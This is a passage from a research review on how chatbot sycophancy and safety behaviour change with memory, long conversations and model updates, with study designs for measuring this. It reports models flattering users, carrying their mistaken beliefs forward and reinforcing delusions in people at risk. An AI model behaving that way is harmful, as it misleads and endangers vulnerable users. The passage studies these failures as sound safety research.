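*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each (about 180 turns, including the replies). The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if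 it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, or with a memory profile that a language model distilled from that conversation. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
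| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short user profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the full conversation it was based on, even though the conversation contains more information about the user. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile. A product that adds a similar instruction might get a similar result even if its notes about the user are bland.

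Part of the increase in sycophancy was unrelated to the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated, machine-written conversations as long as the real ones, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. For these models, the added text alone may explain much of the effect of a real conversation.

Bensal and colleagues tested how storing a user's mistaken belief in memory affects a model's later answers. A simulated user expressed a misconception in a conversation of up to eight turns. The model then answered a related multiple-choice question, given either the full conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had made from it. The researchers counted how often a model switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it got right without any context.

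On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time with the full conversation. With notes, it did so 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2% of the time, depending on the memory system. The highest rate was with Mem0, which also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 1.6% to 40.2%. In science and medicine, GPT-5.2's rate rose far less, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the objections to it. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction. Another system, Zep, kept more of what the assistant said, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant had objected.

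This is worrying for someone with a delusion, who by definition does not readily accept correction. Even if the chatbot pushes back carefully in one conversation, the notes might carry only the belief into the next. But the same process can also help. On the moral questions, the stored notes usually led the model to the correct answer when the user had been right and the model wrong.

These figures probably overstate what a typical ChatGPT user would see. In the test, the notes were few and nearly all about the question at hand, but a year of use would produce many unrelated ones. The three memory systems are also products for software developers. Jain and colleagues could not test the memory in commercial chatbots either, because companies do not offer it through their developer interfaces.

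Studies also disagree somewhat about what personalization does. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) used posts from the same Reddit forum and found that personalization increased emotional validation and hedging, but not how often models accepted the user's framing. On a second set of open-ended questions, personalized replies accepted the user's framing less often. Personalization may sometimes make a chatbot gentler without making it agree more, depending on the model and the prompt.

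Users with a long chat history can also misremember what the chatbot told them. Martin might write that it agreed last month that the call could wait, when it had not. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes false memories of this kind and tests whether the model goes along with them.

None of these experiments followed a person for months or scored replies to someone in crisis. They make it plausible that memory would leave a chatbot less likely to disagree with the user, at least in some models. GPT-5.1's result suggests this isn't inevitable.

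### The model behind the name

After updating GPT-4o several times, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back when paying users complained. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The GPT-5.1 models, which dated from November 2025, left ChatGPT on March 11, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

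Defaults and settings changed too. OpenAI said complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. With these controls, two people using the same model on the same day could get quite different replies.

Some users were very upset by the loss of GPT-4o. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to a close friend and wrote, "I cried all morning." *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) coded 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found signs of a personal bond in 402 (27%). Others had practical complaints, such as losing a tool they had built their work around. In the larger collection behind *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), about 30% of the posts that could be coded concerned experiences with GPT-4o or trust in OpenAI. People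 who join a campaign are a self-selected group, so these shares can't show how common attachment was among all users.

The campaigners often called the newer models cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT generations, disputes this in its title. In any case, a user's sense that a chatbot has gotten worse is a poor measure of its safety. If GPT-4o had told Martin to trust his own judgment and its successor had told him to call his psychiatrist, he might well have felt that he had lost a friend, even if the newer model's advice was safer.

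For these reasons, simply comparing someone's first and last months is unreliable. Suppose a year of accumulated memory triples the chance of an unsafe reply, and over the same year a new model cuts it to a third. The person's logs would show no change, although a new user with an empty memory would get a third as many unsafe replies from the same model. If the new model were less safe instead, the logs would show a decline in safety even if memory had no effect.

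Changes in the chatbot's replies to a user around April 2025, a month that matters a lot in the lawsuits, are especially hard to explain. OpenAI released the flattering update that month and also began drawing on past chats for memory, so either or both could have caused a change that spring.

Comparing many users over time can also mislead, because those who remain after a year differ from those who leave. In *Living with AI Companions*, people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it a year later. Average use per remaining user could therefore rise even if nobody's habits changed. Likewise, the people who kept choosing GPT-4o after August 2025 probably included many of its most attached users, so differences between their conversations and GPT-5 conversations would partly reflect differences between the users.

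### What a month of use did to people

Randomized trials avoid some of these problems by assigning each person a chatbot at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The trial assigned 981 people to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal). It measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

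The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these. Heavier use was linked to worse outcomes regardless of condition, but Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use, and lonely people may have had more reason to write. Every condition also included a chatbot, so comparing them cannot show whether four weeks of use was better or worse than none.

Use in the trial was also fairly light, with roughly 300,000 messages in total, or about 11 per person per day. By the Raines' count, Adam had more chats with ChatGPT in one day in April 2025 than the average participant had messages in the whole month.

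In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled how strongly a chatbot's replies encouraged friendship with users. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

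To vary the model's behavior, they found a direction in its internal activity, much as Lu and colleagues did for the assistant axis. Adding this direction made the model warmer, more humorous and more likely to claim feelings or experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Participants used the model at one of five strengths, from −1 to +1, where 0 leaves it unchanged. The team also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the model could see their earlier chats.

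The table gives the average effect of the warmer models compared with the colder ones, and of emotional topics compared with political ones. The first six outcomes use scales from 0 to 100, and the last is in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Warm versus cold model | Emotional versus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
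| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) | −0.06 SD |

The warm models' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session. People's sadness when conversations ended increased by about 2 points a week across all conditions, and slightly faster with the warmer models. Most of that increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect an ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

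Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which resembles the early stages of dependence. Over the month, 23% of participants followed that pattern. About a quarter would do so if liking and wanting both moved at random, so that number alone is not very alarming. The comparison between randomized groups is better evidence. For every 23 people assigned to a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who had both a warm model and emotional conversations, it was one more in every 11.

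The effects of warmth on attachment peaked at a strength of about 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a warmth of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already closer to that peak than to the cold end of the scale.

Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats made little difference. Participants easily noticed that it remembered them, and this made the chatbot seem a little more like a friend (+3 points) and AI seem somewhat more conscious (+4.5 points). It had no detectable effect on how engaging they found the chatbot or on their emotional and social health. This suggests that if memory is dangerous, it is more because it changes the chatbot's replies than because it makes people attached.

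The health results rule out a large average effect. For the warm models, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 SD. The small disadvantage of discussing emotional topics may reflect a missed benefit rather than harm, because people who discussed politics for a month did slightly better than a separate group who had only one conversation. But the team did not randomly assign people between those two groups. Like other trials with ordinary users, this one probably included very few people in crisis.

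In this trial, nobody updated the model during the month, an advantage that studies of commercial chatbots usually lack. Each person's version and its strength stayed fixed, but their reactions still changed. So at least some of the changes over weeks of use can occur without any change to the model.

Two smaller experiments found little benefit from talking to a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed 183 people for 21 days and found no significant effect on their social health or relationships. According to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, a preregistered experiment from 2026 found that daily chats with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily chats with a supportive chatbot.

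### Studies that lasted longer

Studies lasting several months or a year have produced mixed results. Severely lonely students in China who used the companion chatbot Replika became less lonely over one, three and five months (Hedrih, 2025, *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*). This result may not apply to people with an average social life.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use predicted no significant change, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. The first result suggests that chatbot use increases loneliness, while the second suggests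 that feeling disconnected increases chatbot use. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, PsyPost reported, which makes it harder to choose between these explanations.

The year-long survey of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* linked sustained use to lower wellbeing, mostly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The link is weak, since someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would be only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in wellbeing as a result of spending less time with others. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they already had less company.

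Neither year-long survey assigned anyone to use a chatbot or held the products fixed. The surveys are useful for judging whether a month is long enough to see an effect, but not for identifying which product or version caused it.

### Whether the chatbot itself changed

These trials measure effects on people, but almost nothing public measures whether a deployed chatbot's safety behavior toward one person changes over months. Either can change without the other, since an unsafe reply may do no lasting harm, and a chatbot whose behavior never changes can still make someone more dependent.

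The closest study, by Chu, Wu and colleagues, had mixed results, so it is unclear whether the chatbot became less safe. The study was also short, at four weeks, compared with the periods in the lawsuits.

Existing data could provide a better answer. Fang and colleagues compared the chatbot's behavior across conditions, and the messages from their study could also be scored for safety week by week. Chatbot companies have years of conversations and the date of every model change, so they could check whether people with long histories get worse answers than new users who send similar messages on the same day.

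## How can the effect of conversation length be studied?

Researchers can study the effect of length within a single conversation by changing the history and keeping almost everything else the same. A developer interface makes this easy because it accepts any earlier conversation the researcher sends, including chatbot replies that the model never wrote. Researchers can't isolate the effect of length over a year of real use because too many other things change during that time.

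### The same message after different histories

The most direct method is to send the same test message after histories of, say, 0, 10, 50 and 200 turns and compare how often the reply is unsafe. For Martin, the message would be his question about whether to tell his psychiatrist that he has stopped taking his tablets. Because the message never changes, a rising failure rate can't come from more alarming final messages. Testing every length on the same day with the same model version also rules out product changes. Longer conversations don't get more chances to fail, because each history produces only one scored reply.

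The history still has to be taken apart. A longer real conversation contains more text, but usually also more distress from the user and more poor replies from the chatbot. A researcher can vary these separately, keeping the number of tokens equal:

| History before Martin's question | Compare it with | A higher failure rate would point to |
|---|---|---|
| 200 turns about gardening | No history | The amount of text |
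| 200 turns from a distressed Martin, with careful replies | Gardening | What the user wrote |
| The same messages from Martin, with poor replies | Careful replies | The model's own earlier replies |

Researchers can also separate the effect of turns from the effect of tokens. A conversation with 200 turns of 200 tokens and one with 50 turns of 800 tokens both total 40,000 tokens, so any difference in safety behavior between them would come from the number of turns or how the text is divided.

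One weakness of the gardening control is that the question about psychiatric medication abruptly changes the subject. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) found in *Time-To-Inconsistency* that models under pressure to abandon a correct answer were much more likely to give in when the user's latest prompt differed sharply from the one before. They tested exam questions, but a sudden change of subject might also make safety replies less reliable. Putting the same few linking turns before the question in every condition would reduce the problem. In the comparison between careful and poor replies, Martin's messages must make sense after either kind, so he can't react much to the chatbot, and the conversation becomes a little unnatural.

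Nicholls and colleagues used a similar design, with histories of 0, 50 and 116 turns, but had no equivalent of the gardening condition. Sterna and colleagues also criticize the Nicholls script as less controlled because it was adaptive. This criticism is only partly fair, because the researcher adapted to GPT-5 while writing the conversation but then gave all five models the same text.

The larger limitation is that Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply from each model to each of the 12 test messages at each of the three lengths. When they collected five more replies in each of two conditions, one model took the same position every time, while the other gave the same unsafe answer four times and hedged once. A single reply would usually have shown the second model's tendency, but it can't distinguish a failure rate of 80% from one of 60%.

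When a test uses real histories, the set of conversations can also change as the length increases. Moore and colleagues dealt with this for two of their measures by repeating the analysis on a constant set of passages. Anyone adding real history to a test should do the same for every measure.

### Replaying a real conversation

In a replay, a newer model continues a conversation that a real person had with an older one, so the person's messages are more realistic than scripted ones. Anthropic used this method in a December 2025 test on suicide and self-harm, where scores ranged from 36% for Opus 4.1 to 91% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran the test without Claude's usual system prompt, so the scores reflect the models more than the product.

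Because the new model is given replies it did not write, a replay measures whether the model can recover from a bad conversation, but not how often it would have gotten into one. If Opus 4.5 would have directed Martin to his psychiatrist at depth 2, it might never have reached the history used in the replay.

Anthropic's sycophancy results show how much this can matter. In a simulated audit, one Claude model played out a troubling scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model being tested, and another graded the replies. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions (lower is better). In the replay, the same three models corrected course in only 10% to 37% of conversations. They may rarely start flattering but have trouble stopping once the history contains flattery, or many of the replayed conversations may have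 needed no correction.

Anthropic later tested Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview by replaying conversations about personal guidance in which earlier models had been sycophantic. This selection makes a low score easier to interpret. But researchers who choose conversations because they went badly should also rerun the original model, as Moore and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

Replays are hard to continue beyond the next reply. Suppose the new model tells Martin to call his psychiatrist. His next message in the log thanks the chatbot for agreeing with him, which no longer makes sense. Moore and colleagues avoid this contradiction by scoring each new reply, discarding it and returning to the original conversation. This tests the model separately at successive points, but it can't show whether a better reply at turn 40 would have prevented the crisis at turn 400.

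### Many continuations from one point

Chatbots choose words partly at random, so a single continuation is weak evidence of how a conversation was likely to go. In a branching study, researchers stop the conversation at one point and generate many continuations from there.

A good way to measure the effect of one reply is to copy a conversation and vary only that reply. For example, a researcher could make two copies of Martin's conversation at depth 60, add a reply that praises his instincts to one and a cautious reply to the other, and have a simulated user continue each copy many times. If 20% of continuations turn unsafe after the cautious reply and 40% after the flattering one, about 80 continuations of each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would apply only to that conversation, so the researcher would need to repeat the experiment with others.

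Paired conversations in *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026), a test of mental health support in Chinese, suggest that models are more likely to cross an ethical boundary if they keep offering step-by-step guidance or concrete commitments, while short, repeated refusals are more stable. But models that refuse briefly may also be safer for other reasons. An experiment could swap the two kinds of reply within one model's conversations to separate the effect of the reply from other differences between models.

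A researcher can follow every branch of a short conversation. Salmani and Lewis did this in ten trees of 2,048 conversations for each model and request, then sampled single paths for longer conversations.

A complete tree contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. All 2,048 conversations in a tree start from one of two first replies, so the first-reply rates in this experiment rest on only 20 replies. A safe rate of 85% means 17 out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%. The sixth-reply rates rest on thousands of replies, but these all follow from the same 20 first replies. Chance variation in those first replies could easily produce a decline of five percentage points, but the decline that Salmani and Lewis found is too large for it to explain.

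### Time to the first failure

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis, can also describe how long a conversation stays safe. Its central quantity is the hazard, *h*ₖ, the probability that reply *k* is unsafe given that every earlier reply was safe. The chance of getting through *n* replies without a failure is then:

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

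The hazard differs from the share of all replies that are unsafe, because that share also counts conversations that have already failed. In *TAF-MED*, 2,915 of the 4,000 conversations began with a safe reply. The second reply was unsafe in 1,565 of those, a hazard of 53.7%. Of the remaining 1,350 conversations, 224 had an unsafe third reply, a hazard of 16.6%. The chance that a conversation with a safe first reply also had safe second and third replies is therefore (1 − 0.537) × (1 − 0.166), or about 39%.

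Over all 4,000 conversations, 53.1% of third replies were unsafe, but most of those replies came in conversations that had already failed. Someone who saw only the overall figure could wrongly conclude that the third reply was nearly as dangerous as the second.

The overall hazard can fall even if the model doesn't become safer. Suppose half of all conversations have a hazard of 40% at every reply and the other half have a hazard of 2%. The overall hazard is 21% at the first reply but only about 7% at the fifth, because most of the high-hazard conversations have failed by then. The same effect can hide a real decline in safety, so researchers should estimate the hazard separately for different kinds of request or user.

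**Conversations that end early.** Many conversations end before a failure occurs because the user leaves or the test reaches its limit. Statisticians call these conversations censored. Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations fail at the first reply, 30 users then leave, and 6 of the remaining 60 conversations fail at the second reply. Counting failures gives 16 in 100. But the hazard was 10% at both replies, so the chance of a failure within two replies is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The count is too low because it treats the 30 users who left as if they had received a safe second reply.

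This correction assumes that people who leave would have faced the same risk as people who stay. That is doubtful with real users, because someone who wants agreement may leave after a careful reply and stay after a flattering one. Longer conversations would then be more likely to be ones in which the chatbot flatters the user. With simulated users, the researcher can avoid the problem by running every conversation to the same length.

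In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave models a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, the model could take a small reward and stop or wait for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs, 6.2% took the small reward at the first step and 17.6% took it at some point. After the first step, the hazard, or the chance that a model still waiting would take the small reward, averaged about 0.7% per step. The risk was therefore much higher at the first step than the average for later steps, which the 17.6% total does not show.

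Bogdanov and colleagues also fitted a regression that a safety researcher could adapt:

log(*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)) = α for that step + effects of the experimental conditions

In a chatbot study, the conditions would include how alarming the latest message is. If the α values still rise from one reply to the next, something other than the measured conditions is increasing the hazard, as would happen if safety behavior declined over long conversations.

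Li, Krishnan and Padman applied several survival models to 36,951 rounds of dialogue with nine language models. They kept only conversations that began with a correct answer and followed them for up to eight attempts to change it. They report that abrupt shifts in the user's prompts raised the risk of failure at a given round, while a large total amount of shifting seemed to protect against failure. The protective effect may be partly circular, because longer conversations have more time to accumulate shifts and some of the survival models used totals for the whole conversation. Another of their survival models avoided this problem by comparing conversations at the same round.

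Survival analysis stops at the first failure, so it is unsuitable if recovery matters. In *TAF-MED*, about one in five conversations with an unsafe second reply (495 of 2,521) had a safe third reply. Cheng and colleagues ended each conversation at the first breach, so their data can't show whether the models would have recovered. A better study would let conversations continue after a failure and estimate the rates of change from safe to unsafe and back.

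### A study plan with numbers

Suppose a researcher suspects that Martin's question gets an unsafe answer 5% of the time with no history and 10% after 200 turns. The usual formula for the number of conversations needed at each length is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.05, *p*₂ is 0.10 and *p̄* is their average, 0.075. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The study needs about 435 conversations at each length. Detecting rarer failures takes far more conversations, about 2,320 per length for a rise from 1% to 2%.

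The plan uses the three kinds of history in the table above at 10, 50 and 200 turns, plus a condition with no history. That makes ten conditions and 4,350 scored replies. The shorter histories can be the opening turns of the longer ones, so the researcher needs only 435 full histories of each kind, or 1,305 in all. For computing costs, Moore and colleagues' accounts are a useful guide. They estimated that GPT-5.4 cost $1,232 for 452 million input tokens and the replies, or about $2.70 per million, and that the judge model cost about $1.30 per million. At 200 tokens a turn, and assuming that clinicians charge $150 an hour, the budget is:

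| Item | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two models write 1,305 histories of 200 turns | 5.2 billion input tokens | $14,000 |
| The tested model writes 4,350 replies | 68 million input tokens | $180 |
| A judge model reads each reply and its full history | 68 million input tokens | $90 |
| Two clinicians each check 400 replies, at five minutes a reply | 67 hours | $10,000 |

The total is around $24,000, most of it for writing the histories and paying the clinicians. Discounts for text the models have already processed would lower the bill, and a team with suitable histories could test another model for a few hundred dollars.

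The 435 conversations must be largely independent. If 29 invented people supply 15 conversations each, and the results of any two conversations from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 435 provide only about as much information as 181 independent ones. Getting the statistical power of 435 independent conversations would take about 70 people with 15 conversations each. The wording of the test message should also vary, because 435 replies to one sentence only show how the model handles that sentence.

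The researcher should also choose the main comparison in advance. Comparing each of the nine histories with the no-history condition creates nine chances of a false alarm. Correcting for this with a stricter significance threshold would raise the number of conversations needed to about 725 per condition.

### Can the labels be trusted?

The plan depends on simulated users, and researchers can check whether their messages express the intended mental state. Aquilina and colleagues had two raters with clinical psychology training label a sample of simulated messages. Their labels matched the intended level of distress well (kappa 0.81) and the intended presence of a delusion moderately well (0.57). This doesn't establish that a real person in that state would write such messages. A stricter test would mix simulated messages with ones donated by real users and ask clinicians to tell them apart.

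Errors by the judge model may be a more serious problem. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the true rate of unsafe replies rose from 5% to 10%, the measured rate would rise from 9.25% to 13.5%. Detecting that rise would take about 875 conversations at each length instead of 435.

A judge whose error rate changes with conversation length is worse. If a long, hostile history leads the judge to wrongly flag 10% of safe replies instead of 5%, a chatbot with a constant failure rate of 5% would appear to go from 9.25% to 14% entirely because of the judge. Salmani and Lewis warn of this kind of influence, and a researcher can test for it by putting identical replies after short and long histories. Any difference in the labels would have to come from the history, and clinicians could then decide whether it was justified.

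One protection is to show the judge the same amount of conversation every time. Aquilina and colleagues' judge saw at most three earlier turns. A judge with that limit would miss Martin's remark about his tablets if he had made it at depth 20, so the researcher should also give the judge a short note of the relevant facts, identical in every condition.

Researchers should also hide the condition from the judge, whether the judge is a model or a person. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of handling nine invented users over 12 turns. They removed the intervention prompts, the system messages and the models' reasoning before two judge models scored the 27 conversations. Nicholls and colleagues' human raters did not know which model had written a reply, but they did know how much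 conversation history the model had received, so their expectations about long conversations could have influenced the scores.

Clinicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard. In OpenAI's work, clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. How good that is depends on how common bad replies were. At 75% agreement, kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be 0.5 if the raters called half of the replies undesirable, but only about 0.2 if they called one in five undesirable.

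Narrower questions help raters agree. Aquilina and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on whether a reply directed the user to outside help (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but poorly on aspects of empathy (0.27 to 0.49). For Martin, "Did the reply tell him to contact his psychiatrist?" is a better question than "Was the reply appropriate?" The narrower question will miss some harms, such as when a reply gives the right advice in a way that frightens him, so the study should also collect overall judgments from several clinicians and report how often they disagreed.

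### Donated logs and people at risk

Using real chat logs makes a study more realistic but raises privacy problems. A log can contain details about a donor's illness, sex life and finances, and often about relatives who never agreed to take part. Moore and colleagues first used software to find and replace identifying details, then eight team members searched the candidate passages for anything the software had missed. They share only passages they have checked by hand, under a data-use agreement.

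The researchers did not release the longer histories because they could not reliably remove every identifying detail from so much text. The data most useful for studying length are therefore the hardest for other researchers to check. Anonymization can also affect the test. The software sometimes replaced a first name with a full name and professional title, which looks odd in an intimate chat and could help a model detect that it is being tested.

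A few donors can also dominate the results. Moore and colleagues' 18 donors each supplied between 3 and 99 passages, so the team repeated its main comparisons between models 18 times, leaving out a different donor each time. Every difference kept the same direction.

Researchers should not assign people at risk to long conversations with a chatbot they expect to become unsafe. Replays and simulated users avoid this, because no vulnerable person reads the new replies. A trial with real users could be acceptable if it compared the ordinary product with a version that had an added safeguard, so that nobody received less protection than usual. Even then, trained staff would have to watch for signs of crisis and be able to step in. The people who rate the conversations also need support, since reading hundreds of messages about suicide can be distressing.

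### What only developers can do

Outsiders can test a model through a developer interface, but they can't easily run the same experiments in the app that people use. An ordinary chat app doesn't let testers write the chatbot's earlier replies, so they can't supply a prepared history of 200 turns and have to hold each conversation from the beginning. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which compared apps with developer interfaces, covered 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The app's developer could send a prepared history through the complete product, including its memory, filters and routing.

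Developers can also find enough rare cases to study. Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent appear in 0.05% of ChatGPT messages. If 1% of those messages come after depth 200, OpenAI would have to search about 87 million messages to find 435. It could then match each one with a similar message from early in another conversation with the same model on the same day. Its classifier would have to work equally well at both depths, or the late sample might contain more obvious cases than the early one.

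The best experiment open to a developer would generate extra replies that no user sees. When a user sends the 300th message in a conversation, the company could have the model generate two hidden replies, one with the full history and one with only the last few turns, and compare them. Because the person, message and model would be the same, this would measure the effect of the earlier history on real conversations, although it would not separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content. It would also use people's most private messages for research, so the company would need a clear policy and strict limits on who could read the results.

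Outsiders could still choose the questions. In its pilot program with outside institutions, Anthropic ran the studies they proposed with its own analysis tool, first on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then on Claude data. The company says it helped with technical matters and checked for legal risk but did not steer the studies toward flattering results. A partner could use this arrangement to study how often replies to people in distress are unsafe at each point in a conversation.

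## What remedies have been tried, and do they work?

Since August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have retrained their models, changed the instructions and warnings the models receive, and added ways to involve other people when a user seems to be at risk. California, New York and other states have passed laws on chatbots. The best evidence is for retraining and better instructions, but most of it comes from conversations far shorter than those in the lawsuits.

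### Retraining the model

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. It did not say whether that was the share of replies or of whole conversations. A 95% rate per conversation would mean that 5% of conversations contained an unsafe reply, while a 95% rate per reply would mean that 92% of 50-reply conversations did, assuming failures were independent.

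OpenAI's chart of long-conversation results covers users who ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide, so the danger is obvious from the request. In May 2026, OpenAI reported on a harder problem, where earlier parts of a conversation change the meaning of a later request. After new training, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

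OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the absolute failure rate is unknown. If a 50% improvement means 1.5 times as many safe responses, it could describe any of these results:

| Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Still unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% |

On this reading, the starting share can't have been above 67%, because the share afterward can't exceed 100%. At least a third of the earlier responses in the suicide and self-harm test would then have been unsafe. For harm to others, the starting share could have been as high as 86%. (If OpenAI meant that it had halved the failures, the starting share could have been almost anything.)

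A model that is already over 95% reliable can't give 1.5 times as many safe responses, so the October and May tests probably measured different abilities. Martin's request for tips on working through the night is closer to the May test, so a model could have done very well on the October test and still have answered him badly.

Retraining can also lower the failure rate in conversations of every length. OpenAI estimated that in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, responses that fell short of its standards became 65% less common as it introduced the October model and other safeguards. If a per-reply failure rate of 0.1% fell by that much, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 500 replies would drop from 39% to 16%. That would help heavy users even if replies still got somewhat worse as conversations grew longer.

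In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model), OpenAI scored the August model and a later version on difficult cases from real use. The gains were largest where the August model had been weakest. The score for emotional reliance rose from 51% to 98%, while the score for messages showing an intention to self-harm rose from 87% to 93%.

OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains in the company's tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is also better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, including over longer exchanges. The first result is more relevant to people in distress, who usually aren't trying to defeat the safeguards.

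### Tests by outsiders

The nonprofit research lab Transluce published the broadest independent test in August 2026. The test covered over 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 variants of models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Automated judges scored 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. It also found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. Transluce used the same user profiles throughout, so a change in who was using the chatbots cannot explain the improvement. However, it could only test the older models through developer interfaces, and they may have behaved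 differently in the apps people used at the time.

This is good evidence that models have improved, but the conversations averaged only about 20 messages. A model that reinforces delusions in 5% of such conversations might still get much worse between turn 20 and turn 400.

Many of the remaining failures came when a model treated a person's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested it might be about the user's own suicide. Six models tested by the company Mpathic had a similar weakness and generally handled explicit suicide risk better than indirect signs, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Fifty clinicians designed the test's 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long.

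Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. Transluce found that newer models connect people with human support significantly more often than older ones. Both findings could be right if referrals have become more common but chatbots still often fail to make them.

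### System prompts and inserted reminders

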